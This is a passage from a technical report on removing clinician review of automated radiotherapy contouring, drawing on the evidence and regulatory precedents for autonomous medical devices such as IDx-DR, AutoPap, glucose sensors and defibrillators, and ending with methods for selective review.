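### What a hospital tests before use

A hospital has to commission the product, which means checking that it works with the hospital's own scanners, patients and protocols. It can start by checking how the software defines each structure. Varian's software offers two versions of the brainstem and two of the female breast, each following a different guideline. If the hospital chooses the wrong version, the software will accurately outline the wrong region, as happened with the thigh bone in London.

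Physicists can run the software on recent local patients and compare the results with outlines that clinicians approved. If clinicians made those outlines by editing the same software's output, the two will be similar and the agreement score will be too high. A few outlines drawn from scratch give a fairer comparison. Recalculating some treatment plans shows whether the differences affect dose.

The test should cover the hospital's usual scan settings. Varian checked how stable its outlines were when image contrast changed. For the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the two eyes cross, the mean Dice score was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which the FDA summary describes as robust. A department that irradiates tumours near the chiasm might not consider this stable enough. The test should also include patients with metal implants, previous surgery or an unusual position on the couch,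 because they are the most likely to expose a failure.

Commissioning is good at finding consistent errors, such as an outline that always stops a slice too early, but it often misses rare ones. A hospital that planned to drop review would therefore need hundreds of cases, or a way to pool its results with other hospitals.

Software updates need another test. Radformation ran the old and new versions on the same scans to check the structures it had not meant to change. It required the two versions' contours to have a Dice score above 0.99 for large structures, 0.98 for medium and 0.95 for small, with no gap over 3 mm. These limits are far stricter than its limits for accuracy. A hospital can use the same method with a fixed set of stored scans. Passing shows only that the new contours closely match the old ones, including any mistakes in them.

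### How often do unedited outlines fail?

Temple and Rowbottom's study of a commercial head and neck product gives the most useful estimate. They ran the software on 500 patients and compared its outlines of the brainstem, the jawbone and the two parotid glands with an expert's. They counted an outline as a gross failure if its Dice score was more than three standard deviations below the mean expected from a separate set of 50 patients. They then inspected these cases and excluded those where the manual outline was at fault.

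Of the 2,000 outlines, 24 (1.2%) were gross failures. The rate was 0.4% for the brainstem, 2.2% for the jawbone, 1.4% for the left parotid and 0.8% for the right. Unusual anatomy explained 15 failures, dental artefacts (streaks that fillings cause on the scan) explained four, and the patient's position explained three. The other two had no clear cause.

The failure rate is higher per patient than per outline. All 11 jawbone failures were in different patients, so at least 2.2% of patients had a failed outline. The figure could be as high as 4.8% if no patient had more than one failure. The study covered only four organs, while a full head and neck plan may use 20 or more.

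If reviewers caught 70% of these failures, about 0.36% of outlines would reach planning with a gross failure. Without review, 1.2% would. But the study defined failure by overlap, not by dose, and some of the 24 outlines may have been wrong in places that received little radiation. The studies described earlier, which recalculated dose from unedited outlines, had conflicting results about harm. A decision to stop reviewing would need a large study with a dose calculation for every gross failure, and no one has done one yet.

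### Who accepts an outline without editing it?

Clinicians differ widely in how often they accept an outline unchanged. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring*, tested a research system with 17 radiation oncologists in Bangladesh. Each oncologist outlined nine structures, including tumour targets, for 305 patients, once by hand and once starting from the software's outlines, at least four weeks apart. A panel of three oncologists set the reference.

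| Oncologists | Accepted without editing | Overlap by hand | Overlap with software | Minutes by hand | Minutes with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven juniors (under 10 years' experience) | 30.8% | 0.861 | 0.925 | 155 | 31 |
| Five seniors (10–15 years) | 40.8% | 0.905 | 0.949 | 96 | 19 |
| Five experts (20 years or more) | 65.7% | 0.949 | 0.970 | 52 | 13 |

Overlap here is the volume shared by both outlines divided by the total volume they cover, which gives a lower number than the Dice score. The software alone scored 0.923, which is equivalent to a Dice score of about 0.96.

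Juniors edited the most outlines but barely improved the overlap with the reference, which ended at 0.925. Experts edited about a third of the outlines and raised the overlap to 0.970, most likely because they could tell which ones needed work. However, other experts drew the reference outlines, so part of the experts' advantage may come from shared drawing habits.

A manufacturer could not use these percentages as a simple pass mark, because a panel of experts would find the same software twice as acceptable as a panel of juniors would.

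The results may not carry over to other hospitals. The test patients came from the same three hospitals that supplied the training scans. The study also reports unusually close agreement between oncologists, with overlap above 0.95 even for tumours. On 112 patients from a fourth hospital, the software's mean overlap was 0.908, and no patient's average was below 0.75. Ahmed and colleagues have put the system into routine use at Bangladesh Medical University, where an oncologist still reviews and approves every set of outlines.

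### The case for dropping review

The strongest argument for dropping case-by-case review is the time it takes. Review took the Bangladeshi experts 13 minutes per patient and the London oncologists 29. At 13 minutes per patient, experts in a department treating 1,000 patients a year would spend about 217 hours on checking. They could use those hours for the tumour outlines, where judgement matters more. Ahmed and colleagues report that, because there are too few oncologists, patients wait one or two days for outlines that take two to four hours to draw.

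Unedited outlines are also more consistent. Different reviewers change the same outline in different ways, which makes it harder to compare doses between patients or hospitals. A 2026 systematic review cited by Ahmed and colleagues found that automatic contouring generally increases agreement between clinicians, but concluded that review remains necessary. If the software is consistently wrong, every patient gets the same error.

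The argument for skipping review is most pressing in online adaptive radiotherapy, where the team takes a new scan at each session, outlines the organs again and adjusts the plan while the patient lies on the treatment couch. If checking takes 10 minutes per session, a 20-session treatment requires more than three hours of checking. Delay can also make the outline less accurate, because the bladder keeps filling and the bowel moves. A slightly wrong outline used immediately may therefore match the anatomy better than a corrected one that is 15 minutes old.

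### The case for keeping it

Gross failures are now a better reason to review the outlines than average accuracy, which careful editing by juniors barely changed in the Bangladeshi study. Small tests often miss gross failures, which cluster in people with unusual anatomy, who may already have more complicated treatment. A quick look is also most likely to catch errors of this kind, such as a missing or misplaced organ, even if fine editing adds little.

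Reviewers also notice drift and adapt outlines to local protocols. A hospital could replace some of this review with audits and automatic checks, but it would have to show that they catch as much as reviewers do.

The case for skipping review differs between organs. A lung or bladder with clear edges, far from where the dose changes sharply, is a plausible early candidate for unreviewed use, but the optic chiasm and coronary arteries are not, given the scores above.

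### Measurements from outlines that nobody corrects

Some software already turns outlines into measurements without anyone correcting them. Buchner and colleagues describe TotalSegmentator, a research tool that outlines 104 structures on CT with a mean Dice score of 0.943. Its developers applied it to 4,004 scans and found that the aorta tends to be larger in older people. Correcting every outline by hand would have been impractical at that scale. In a study of thousands of people, random errors largely cancel out and a few failures have little effect on the result, but this doesn't help a patient whose own aorta was measured wrongly.

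Brain MRI software comes closest to being used for individual patients without case-by-case review. NeuroQuant, which the FDA first cleared in the 2000s, automatically labels brain structures and reports their volumes. To support a later clearance, its manufacturer compared the software's outlines with experts' and measured how much the volumes changed when the same person was scanned again. The repeat scans matter because doctors use these volumes to look for shrinkage over time. If repeat measurements of an unchanged brain differ by 3%, a real loss of 2% will be hard to see. The radiologist still makes the diagnosis, interpreting the volumes alongside the scan and the patient's symptoms.

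Contouring products for radiotherapy have not gone through that kind of test. The FDA summary for AutoContour lists volume measurement as "not applicable". A hospital that used AutoContour's outlines to track an organ's size would need to establish the bias and repeatability of those measurements itself, because the FDA did not assess them when it cleared the product.

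## Which devices already work without per-case review, and what did they have to show?

Several kinds of device already produce results that patients, clinicians or other machines act on before anyone confirms them. Their manufacturers had to meet targets that were usually fixed before testing and were well short of perfection. The first AI system that the FDA authorised to diagnose a disease on its own missed about one in eight people with the disease it was meant to detect. The FDA accepted this partly because the disease progresses slowly and patients come back for repeat tests. With devices that deliver a drug or a shock, there may be no later chance to correct an error, and their targets differ.

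### A retinal diagnosis without a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have eye examinations as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial tested IDx-DR, a system that lets primary care practices do the examination. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. The doctor passes on the result without interpreting the photographs. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result repeat the test later.

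The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care practices in 2017. The staff who operated the camera had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients' eyes and a scan that shows the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results.

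The reference standard was therefore based on better images than the software analysed. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test, where experts graded the same photographs that the software analysed, but sensitivity in the trial was 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger reference standard, the novice photographers and the less selectively chosen patients. The performance of contouring products could drop similarly, since manufacturers have mostly tested them on stored scans.

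The trial had two sets of targets. The floors were the rates it had to rule out, and the expected rates were the ones the designers assumed when calculating the number of patients.

| Measure | Floor | Expected rate | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that sensitivity exceeded 85%, but this is true only of the estimate. The confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial proved that sensitivity was above 75%, not above 85%. For specificity, the whole interval lies above even the expected rate. Citing 85% as the standard for autonomous diagnosis therefore overstates what IDx-DR had to prove.

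The designers calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. They ended up with 198 and 621. Partway through the trial, they began recruiting people with high blood sugar, who were more likely to have retinopathy. Of the 319 analysed participants recruited this way, 32% had the disease, compared with 19% of the other 500. A statistician who could not see the results triggered the change, and the protocol had specified in advance how to correct the specificity for it. The correction raised specificity from 89.5% to 90.7%.

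The software missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, mostly less serious cases. It detected all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the researchers also used the retinal scans to define sight-threatening disease, the software detected 47 of 51. These groups are small, so the true miss rates are uncertain. With 37 of 38 detected, the true rate could be almost 14%.

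Of the 581 people who received a negative result, 4.3% had the disease. Of the 238 who received a positive result, 27% did not have it and were referred to an eye specialist unnecessarily. Specialists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies involved different patients, so they do not prove that IDx-DR is better, but they show that patients would otherwise have had an imperfect examination or, in many cases, none.

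IDx, which made the software and was founded by Abràmoff, paid for the trial. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the images and results from the company until the data were final.

### What happened to the unreadable photographs?

IDx-DR does not always give a diagnosis. It first checks whether the photographs are in focus, well exposed and correctly positioned. If they aren't, the operator retakes them. After three failed attempts, the operator dilates the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try three more times.

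In the trial, 33 people still had no result. Ten of them, or 30%, had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher share than among people with readable photographs. Leaving them out could therefore make the device look better than it is. If all ten counted as misses, sensitivity would fall to 173 out of 208, or 83%. However, doctors are instructed to retest or refer anyone without a result. If all 33 went to a specialist, the whole process would find 183 of the 208, or 88%, but it would also refer 23 more people without the disease, lowering the observed specificity from 89.5% to 86.3%.

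Another 40 people had no usable grade from the reading centre. The researchers recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, and specificity was 89.8%. Both were still above their floors. The FDA's summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, gives the number of people without a software result as 33 in one place and 38 in another, a difference too small to change the conclusion.

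Contouring software would benefit from the same two safeguards. A developer can let the software refuse a scan and score each refusal by what the hospital would then do with that scan. Without a rule for scoring refusals, software could appear more accurate by refusing every difficult case.

### The conditions the FDA attached

IDx applied for De Novo classification of IDx-DR in January 2018, and the FDA granted it in April. The FDA put the device in class II, so the absence of a specialist did not by itself require the route for high-risk devices. The device may be used only for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with photographs from one model of camera.

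IDx-DR looks for only one disease. In the trial, it gave negative results to six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of the 26 people with certain other retinal changes. These results did not count as errors because the software was not designed to find those abnormalities. A specialist examining the eye might have noticed them, so the FDA required a warning that the device does not screen for other diseases.

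As part of the decision, the FDA created special controls for all retinal diagnostic software of this type. Manufacturers must:

- test the software in the conditions in which people will use it, and report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals
- measure how much results vary between operators and cameras
- avoid treating several samples from one patient as independent without justification
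- train operators and test whether the training works
- define in advance which software changes could affect safety or effectiveness
- warn users that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that follow-up is critical.

For the second requirement, IDx tested 24 people ten times each, using three operators and two cameras. The software rejected five of the 240 sets of photographs. The result was the same every time for 23 people and changed once for the other. This is strong evidence of consistency, but consistent software can repeat the same mistake, so the company also needed the main trial.

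The special controls do not set a minimum sensitivity or specificity. A later product, AEYE-DS, had to exceed 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, so two devices with the same permitted task had different targets. In a study of 531 people, AEYE-DS reached 93.0% and 91.4%. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, most of whom work for the manufacturer, report on three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total.

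Updates can require much less new evidence. For version 2.3 of IDx-DR, the manufacturer reanalysed photographs from the 2017 trial, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity 90.1%, almost unchanged. Reusing the photographs is a good way to check that an update has not made the software worse on those patients, but it provides weaker evidence about new patients, especially if the developers had learned from the earlier results.

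The product is now called LumineticsCore. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed it. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which may reassure clinics but does not change the device's error rate. The review describes this arrangement as exceptional.

### AutoPap: slides that nobody reads

Two decades before IDx-DR, the FDA allowed laboratories to use a machine called AutoPap to select some cervical smears that needed no human reading. Traditionally, a laboratory worker examines every slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. AutoPap scanned the slides first and ranked them by how likely they were to be abnormal.

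In May 1998, the FDA approved AutoPap to exempt up to 25% of the slides it processed successfully from human reading, according to Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the approval record. AutoPap also had to select the riskiest slides, at least 15%, for a second human reading. For every 1,000 successfully processed slides, the laboratory would therefore leave up to 250 unread, read at least 750, and read at least 150 of those again.

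This is selective review with coverage of at most 25%. The laboratory could not use the device for slides it had labelled high-risk, so patients with a known reason for concern still had a human reader. The approval at first covered only one method of preparing slides. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* reports that the FDA extended it to a second method in 2001.

An FDA advisory panel rejected an application from NeoPath, the manufacturer, in September 1996, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING* reports that NeoPath returned with prospective data from about 31,500 slides, and the panel then voted 8–0 to recommend approval with conditions. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* puts the study at more than 25,000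 patient slides from five laboratories. The two counts may refer to different stages of the same study.

*The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) compared AutoPap with the laboratories' usual manual process. Oncology NEWS International reports that AutoPap reduced both missed abnormalities and false alarms. Comparing a device with current practice avoids having to choose an acceptable miss rate from scratch, but the result depends on how good the laboratories are, since a device could outperform a careless laboratory and still miss too many cancers.

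A later British trial, *MAVARIC*, produced less favourable results for automation, though not for the unread slides. It compared manual reading with automation-assisted reading, which included a successor to AutoPap that also directed people to suspicious parts of a slide. Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive for moderate or severe precancerous changes. The absolute loss was 6.3 percentage points, according to LabMedica's *Manual cytology preferred to automatic method*, and the researchers advised against using automation for primary screening.

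In most of the missed cases, the system had presented the abnormality but the reader did not recognise it. The slides set aside without reading made up 22% of the total but contained only 3.1% of the precancerous changes that the trial detected. LabMedica reports that this figure would have been below 1% if the system had set aside only routine screening samples. The weak point was apparently the combination of person and machine, so a poor result for assisted use does not necessarily rule out leaving a carefully chosen share of slides unreviewed.

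### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a chest X-ray on its own only if it classifies it as normal with high confidence, and sends the rest to a radiologist. It received European certification as a class IIb device in 2022.

A Danish team led by Louis Plesner tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients and published the results in 2023. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It missed one of the 617 X-rays with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones.

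The software cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays with high confidence, or 7.8% of all X-rays in the study. It also cleared ten abnormal X-rays, so 10 of its 130 normal reports, or 7.7%, were wrong. The error rate was this high despite a sensitivity of 99.1% because most of these hospital patients had something abnormal. In a healthier population, a larger share of the cleared X-rays would really be normal. To decide whether it can trust an unreviewed "normal", a hospital needs to know what share of normal reports are wrong among its own patients and how serious the misses are.

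ChestLink's certification does not guarantee that a hospital can use it without human review, because other laws, such as the UK's radiation rules, may still require a person to evaluate each X-ray.

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of skin lesions in people referred for possible skin cancer. Patients can be discharged based on its result without a dermatologist seeing the lesion. Some NHS hospitals first had dermatologists recheck the cases that DERM classified as benign, then dropped that step. In 2025 DERM received European certification in class III, the highest risk class, and NICE conditionally recommended it for NHS use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence.

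With both products, a person assesses suspicious results, so a false alarm does relatively little harm. Missing a skin cancer is more dangerous than missing early retinopathy, because a melanoma can spread within months and a discharged patient may have no later appointment at which someone would discover the error.

### Glucose sensors that control insulin

An automated insulin dosing system reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts an insulin pump. Nobody can check each reading, because a new one arrives every five minutes, including while the patient sleeps. If the sensor reads far too high, the pump may deliver enough insulin to cause dangerously low blood sugar.

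The FDA wrote numerical requirements for this type of sensor into regulation. They appear in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), which formalised a March 2018 decision on the Dexcom G6. The manufacturer must compare sensor readings with laboratory blood measurements and calculate the share of readings within each tolerance. The lower 95% confidence bound for that share, not just the observed share, must exceed the minimum. The table shows the adult requirements and the G6 results, which Innolitics reproduces from the FDA's summary. Glucose levels are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and 70 and 180 mg/dL are about 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre.

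| Sensor reading | Tolerance | Lower bound must exceed | G6 share within tolerance | G6 lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | ±15 mg/dL | 85% | 88.5% | 85.4% |
| Below 70 | ±40 mg/dL | 98% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 70 to 180 | ±15% | 70% | 74.1% | 71.4% |
| 70 to 180 | ±40% | 99% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Above 180 | ±15% | 80% | 85.5% | 82.8% |
| Above 180 | ±40% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Whole range | ±20% | 87% | 89.5% | 88.2% |

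Each range has a narrow tolerance for ordinary accuracy and a wide one for serious errors, so a sensor that was very accurate most of the time but wildly wrong 5% of the time would fail. The ranges are based on the sensor's reading, not the patient's true glucose, which makes sense because the pump has only the reading to act on.

The regulation also requires that, in the study, the sensor never read below 70 mg/dL when the blood level is above 180, or above 180 when the blood level is below 70. The second error is particularly dangerous because a pump could respond by giving insulin to someone whose glucose is already low. The regulation also limits errors in the trend, since a pump may act on where glucose is heading. If glucose is falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute, no more than 1% of readings may show it rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute. The same limit applies in the opposite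 direction.

The regulation sets no minimum number of patients, but the confidence bounds make a very small study unlikely to pass. The G6 results come from 159 adults, who supplied 1,920 pairs of measurements with a sensor reading below 70. If the pairs had been independent, the lower bound for the narrow tolerance would have been about 87.3%. The reported bound, which allows for repeated readings from the same people, was 85.4%, roughly what 290 independent pairs would give. This was only 0.4 points above the minimum.

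A device can pass and still make many errors. A sensor takes 288 readings a day, and if all of them are between 70 and 180, about two would be off by more than 40% at the G6's observed rate. These errors probably cluster, for example because one sensor is faulty, so most days might have none and a few might have many. The next readings can correct a brief error, but not if the sensor stays wrong for hours.

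Even if none of 1,920 independent low readings had been a banned error, the true rate could still be almost 0.16%. That upper bound is higher for clustered readings.

The G6 was less accurate in children than in adults at low readings. Among children's sensor readings below 70 mg/dL, only 76.1% were within 15 mg/dL of the blood value, with a lower confidence bound of 67.5%. For readings within 40 mg/dL, the lower bound was 88.8%, while the adult requirement is 98%. The FDA still authorised the G6 from the age of two. The regulation requires either data showing similar accuracy in children and adults or a justification for not providing such data, and the FDA decides whether either is acceptable.

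The same data are more reassuring when sorted by true glucose. When children's blood glucose was below 70 mg/dL, the sensor was within 15 mg/dL in 87.4% of the 356 cases and within 40 mg/dL in all of them. The sensor therefore gave some false lows but did not miss a real low by a wide margin. A false low would normally lead a pump to give less insulin, which is usually less dangerous in the short term than giving too much.

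The manufacturer also had to test substances that could distort the readings. Paracetamol had caused falsely high readings in earlier Dexcom sensors, so a separate study gave 1,000 mg to adults wearing the G6. The average relative error rose only from 7% to 8%. But in laboratory tests at much higher concentrations, the sensor overestimated a glucose level of 60 mg/dL by up to 70 mg/dL, and the instructions warn against exceeding the recommended dose of paracetamol.

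The remaining safeguards depend on the user. The G6 is not for pregnant women, people on dialysis or critically ill patients, and users must rely on a fingerstick meter for the first two hours and whenever their symptoms do not match the reading. But people may stop paying attention to a system that usually works, and Agler lists this loss of awareness among the risks of autonomous devices.

The FDA also classifies sensors by permitted use. One product code covers sensors that can send readings to automated dosing systems. Another, under the same regulation, covers sensors for people who control their treatment manually and specifically excludes automated dosing.

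### Defibrillators and blood-pressure monitors

An automated external defibrillator analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm and decides whether to deliver a shock. Some models deliver it themselves, while others ask a bystander to press a button. The button lets the bystander make sure nobody is touching the patient, but pressing it is not a medical review, because most bystanders cannot interpret a heart rhythm. Waiting for someone who can would often be worse than accepting a small risk of error.

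In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended performance targets for public defibrillators. Manufacturers test the defibrillators' software on stored recordings that experts have labelled, with a minimum number of recordings for each type of rhythm.

| Rhythm | Correct decision | Minimum recordings | Target for correct decisions | Lower 90% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart pumping | Shock | 200 | Above 90% | 87% |
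| Rapid ventricular tachycardia, a very fast rhythm from the lower chambers | Shock | 50 | Above 75% | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | 100 | Above 99% | 97% |
| Other rhythms such as atrial fibrillation | No shock | 30 | Above 95% | 88% |
| No electrical activity | No shock | 100 | Above 95% | 92% |

The sensitivity targets apply to the first two rows and the specificity targets to the others. The sample sizes and bounds fit together. With 200 recordings and 90% correct decisions, the lower bound is approximately

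0.90 − 1.28 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.87

The requirement is strictest for a normal rhythm, because an unnecessary shock could do serious harm. Missing a shockable rhythm is also dangerous, but the defibrillator analyses the rhythm again after a couple of minutes, and the rescuer continues chest compressions between analyses. As a second safeguard, the instructions limit its use to people who are unresponsive and not breathing normally.

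These targets apply to recordings without interference. Movement, including chest compressions, can distort the signal, so the device tells people to stand clear while it analyses the rhythm. Training and instructions therefore have to recreate the conditions in which the software passed its test. A contouring product that passed its test on standard scans would similarly need a way to block scans taken with different settings.

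Millions of people use automatic blood-pressure cuffs at home without a clinician confirming each reading. ISO 81060-2, the international standard for testing these cuffs, sets a minimum test size and an error limit. A general test needs at least 85 people, normally with three valid comparisons each, or 255 in total. Two trained observers take the reference readings with a stethoscope. The participants must include men and women and cover a range of blood pressures, so a manufacturer cannot test only people with average readings.

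The monitor's mean error must be no more than 5 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) in either direction, and the standard deviation of its errors no more than 8 mmHg. On their own, these limits are fairly loose. If a monitor is at both limits and its errors are normally distributed, about 30% of its readings will be wrong by more than 10 mmHg.

A second criterion averages each person's errors and limits how much those averages vary between people. If the overall mean error is zero, their standard deviation can be no more than 6.95 mmHg, and the limit falls as the mean error grows. This keeps the average error within 10 mmHg for about 85% of people. The criterion matters because repeating a measurement can cancel random errors, but not an error that the monitor always makes on a particular person's arm.

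Even so, 85 people are too few to detect rare failures. Even if the monitor worked for all 85, it could still fail badly in 3.5% of people. The standard is adequate largely because people can repeat a reading, and doctors do not normally diagnose high blood pressure from a single measurement.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases that have the clearest requirements.

| Device | What testers compared it with | Main requirement | If the device gives no result |
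|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Specialist grading of better images | Sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5% | Retest or see an eye specialist |
| AutoPap | Routine laboratory practice | Performance compared with manual reading | A person reads the slide |
| Glucose sensor | Laboratory blood measurements | Minimum share within each tolerance, plus banned errors | Use a fingerstick meter |
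| Defibrillator | Rhythms labelled by experts | Minimum accuracy for each rhythm | Continue chest compressions |
| Blood-pressure monitor | Two observers with stethoscopes | Limits on mean error and spread, in at least 85 people | Measure again |

Each device answers one narrow question, so testers can decide in advance what counts as a correct answer. They can also build the test around the most harmful mistakes, such as a shock to a normal heart or a high glucose reading in someone whose level is low. A general target of 95% accuracy would count all mistakes equally, however harmful they were.

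The tests were often small. IDx-DR's sensitivity was measured in 198 people with the disease, and a defibrillator can meet its target with 50 recordings of rapid ventricular tachycardia. Neither test was large enough to show a failure rate below 1%. Regulators and standards bodies accepted this uncertainty because other parts of the system limit the harm from an error, or because waiting for a person would cause more harm.

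Confidence levels also vary. The defibrillator bound uses 90% confidence, the glucose bound uses 95%, and the IDx-DR trial used the equivalent of 97.5% for each of its two floors. There is no sign of a common rule that more autonomous devices need stronger statistical proof. Autonomy seems to have had more influence on what manufacturers had to test, including novice operators, unreadable images and named extreme errors.

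The comparison is biased towards success because it includes only devices that reached the market. Others may have failed on the evidence, as AutoPap's first application did, or never applied. The cases are therefore a better guide to what regulators have accepted than to what is sufficient for safety.

### Where organ segmentation differs

IDx-DR produces one yes-or-no result from four photographs, while a radiotherapy contouring product may outline 20 or more organs on each scan. A comparable trial of such a product would therefore need criteria for each organ and one for the full set.

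Outlines also have a weaker reference standard, usually another person's drawing of the same scan. But a laboratory can measure blood glucose more accurately than a sensor under the skin, and the Wisconsin readers had better images than IDx-DR.

Most of the autonomous devices can also be designed to favour the safer error. A screening system can refer a patient when the result is uncertain, and a sensor's designers can treat falsely high readings as worse than falsely low ones. For an organ outline, neither direction of error is always safe, because drawing it too small endangers the organ and drawing it too large can shield the tumour.

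Repetition limits the harm from errors more for the other devices than for radiotherapy outlining software. Someone with missed retinopathy can have another test next year, and a glucose sensor produces a new reading in five minutes. A radiotherapy plan may use the same outline for every session over several weeks, so the effect of an error in it accumulates. Online adaptive treatment creates new outlines each day, which could limit the damage from a random failure, but software that outlines a patient's unusual anatomy incorrectly may do so every time.

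IDx-DR reaches people who might otherwise have no eye examination, and a defibrillator acts when no expert is present. Radiotherapy departments, by contrast, already have people who check outlines, so a manufacturer would have to show that treatment is as safe without those checks, or that the time saved justifies any added risk.

When automated contouring fails, a clinician can simply draw or correct the outline, but the failure has to be detected first. That is difficult because many gross failures still produce output that the planning software accepts as complete. An out-of-focus retinal photograph, by contrast, is relatively easy to detect.

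The glucose rule is probably the most useful model for the acceptance criteria. A manufacturer could set a narrow and a wide tolerance for each organ, require confidence bounds for both, and ban errors such as outlining the wrong organ. Suppose it required 90% of bladder outlines to be within 3 mm of the reference everywhere and 99% to be within 10 mm. Demonstrating the second requirement with 95% confidence would take at least 299 patients with no failures. These distances are arbitrary, and a real standard would have to derive them from how outlining errors affect dose.

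## Can review be removed for some cases, or in stages?

A hospital can use software to select which outputs a person checks, or withdraw review gradually as evidence accumulates. Both approaches can fail in ways that are hard to see. In one archive of head and neck outlines, two programs built to identify low-risk outlines let through every completely empty one.

### How selective review works

Selective review adds a second piece of software, often called a router, to the one that produces the output. For organ outlines, it works like this:

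1. The contouring software draws an outline.
2. The router gives the outline a quality score, without knowing the right answer.
3. The router compares the score with a threshold fixed in advance.
4. Outlines that reach the threshold go straight into treatment planning, and the rest go to a clinician.

A stricter threshold lets fewer failures through but leaves more work for clinicians. The table shows a hypothetical set of 10,000 outlines, 200 of which are gross failures.

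| Threshold | Coverage | Outlines reviewed | Gross failures passed | Failure rate among passed outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 1,000 | 60 | 0.67% |
| Medium | 70% | 3,000 | 20 | 0.29% |
| Strict | 40% | 6,000 | 6 | 0.15% |

Moving from the lenient to the medium threshold takes 50 extra reviews for each extra failure referred. Moving from medium to strict takes 214.

Clinicians will not catch every failure that the router refers. If f is the failure rate, s the share of failures that the router refers and r the share of those that reviewers catch, then

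failures reaching planning = f × (1 − s × r)

At the medium threshold, the router refers 90% of failures. If reviewers catch 70% of the failures they see, 0.74 failures per 100 outlines reach planning, compared with 0.6 if they review everything. Selective review would match full review only if reviewers caught 78% of the failures sent to them. They might, because they have fewer outlines to check and know that each one looked suspicious. But 94% of the referred outlines in this example are false alarms, which could make reviewers less attentive. A hospital would have to measure the catch rate under selective review.

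### Scoring an outline by disagreement

The router has no reference standard for a new patient, so it needs an indirect sign of quality. A common one is disagreement between models trained on different parts of the data.

Developers divide the training patients into five equal groups and train five models, each leaving out a different group. All five models then outline the new scan. Five outlines make ten pairs, and the router calculates a Dice score for each pair. The quality score can be the median:

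Q = median of Dice(Mᵢ, Mⱼ) over the ten pairs

where Mᵢ and Mⱼ are the outlines from models i and j. If Q is below the threshold, the outline goes to a clinician. Developers can base the threshold on interobserver variability, so that the router refers a scan when the models disagree more than experts normally would.

This works because leaving out a fifth of the patients barely changes how a model outlines ordinary anatomy. If only a few training patients had a rare variant, some models will have been trained on more of them than others, so their outlines of it are more likely to differ.

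Whether an outline goes to human review can depend on how the pairwise agreement scores are summarised. Suppose four models agree closely and the fifth outlines the wrong structure. Six pairs score 0.90 and four score 0.20, so the median is 0.90, the mean 0.62 and the minimum 0.20. With a threshold of 0.85, the outline passes if the median is used but goes to review if the mean or minimum is used. Using the minimum is the most cautious choice, but it also sends more good outlines to review.

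The method cannot detect mistakes that all the models share. Any two of them share three-quarters of their training data, so if the experts who outlined that data always stopped a slice too early, all five models will probably do the same and agree with each other. The method can also fail when all five models miss the organ. The Dice formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined, and some programs treat two empty outlines as identical and score them 1, which gives the missed organ a perfect quality score.

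### Working to a fixed review budget

With a threshold, the number of referrals varies from day to day. The alternative is to fix the amount of review and direct it to where the software is least certain. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (Brioso, Mondo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on patients due to have their bone marrow and lymph nodes irradiated before a transplant. Their scans have hundreds of slices, too many for a clinician to inspect thoroughly.

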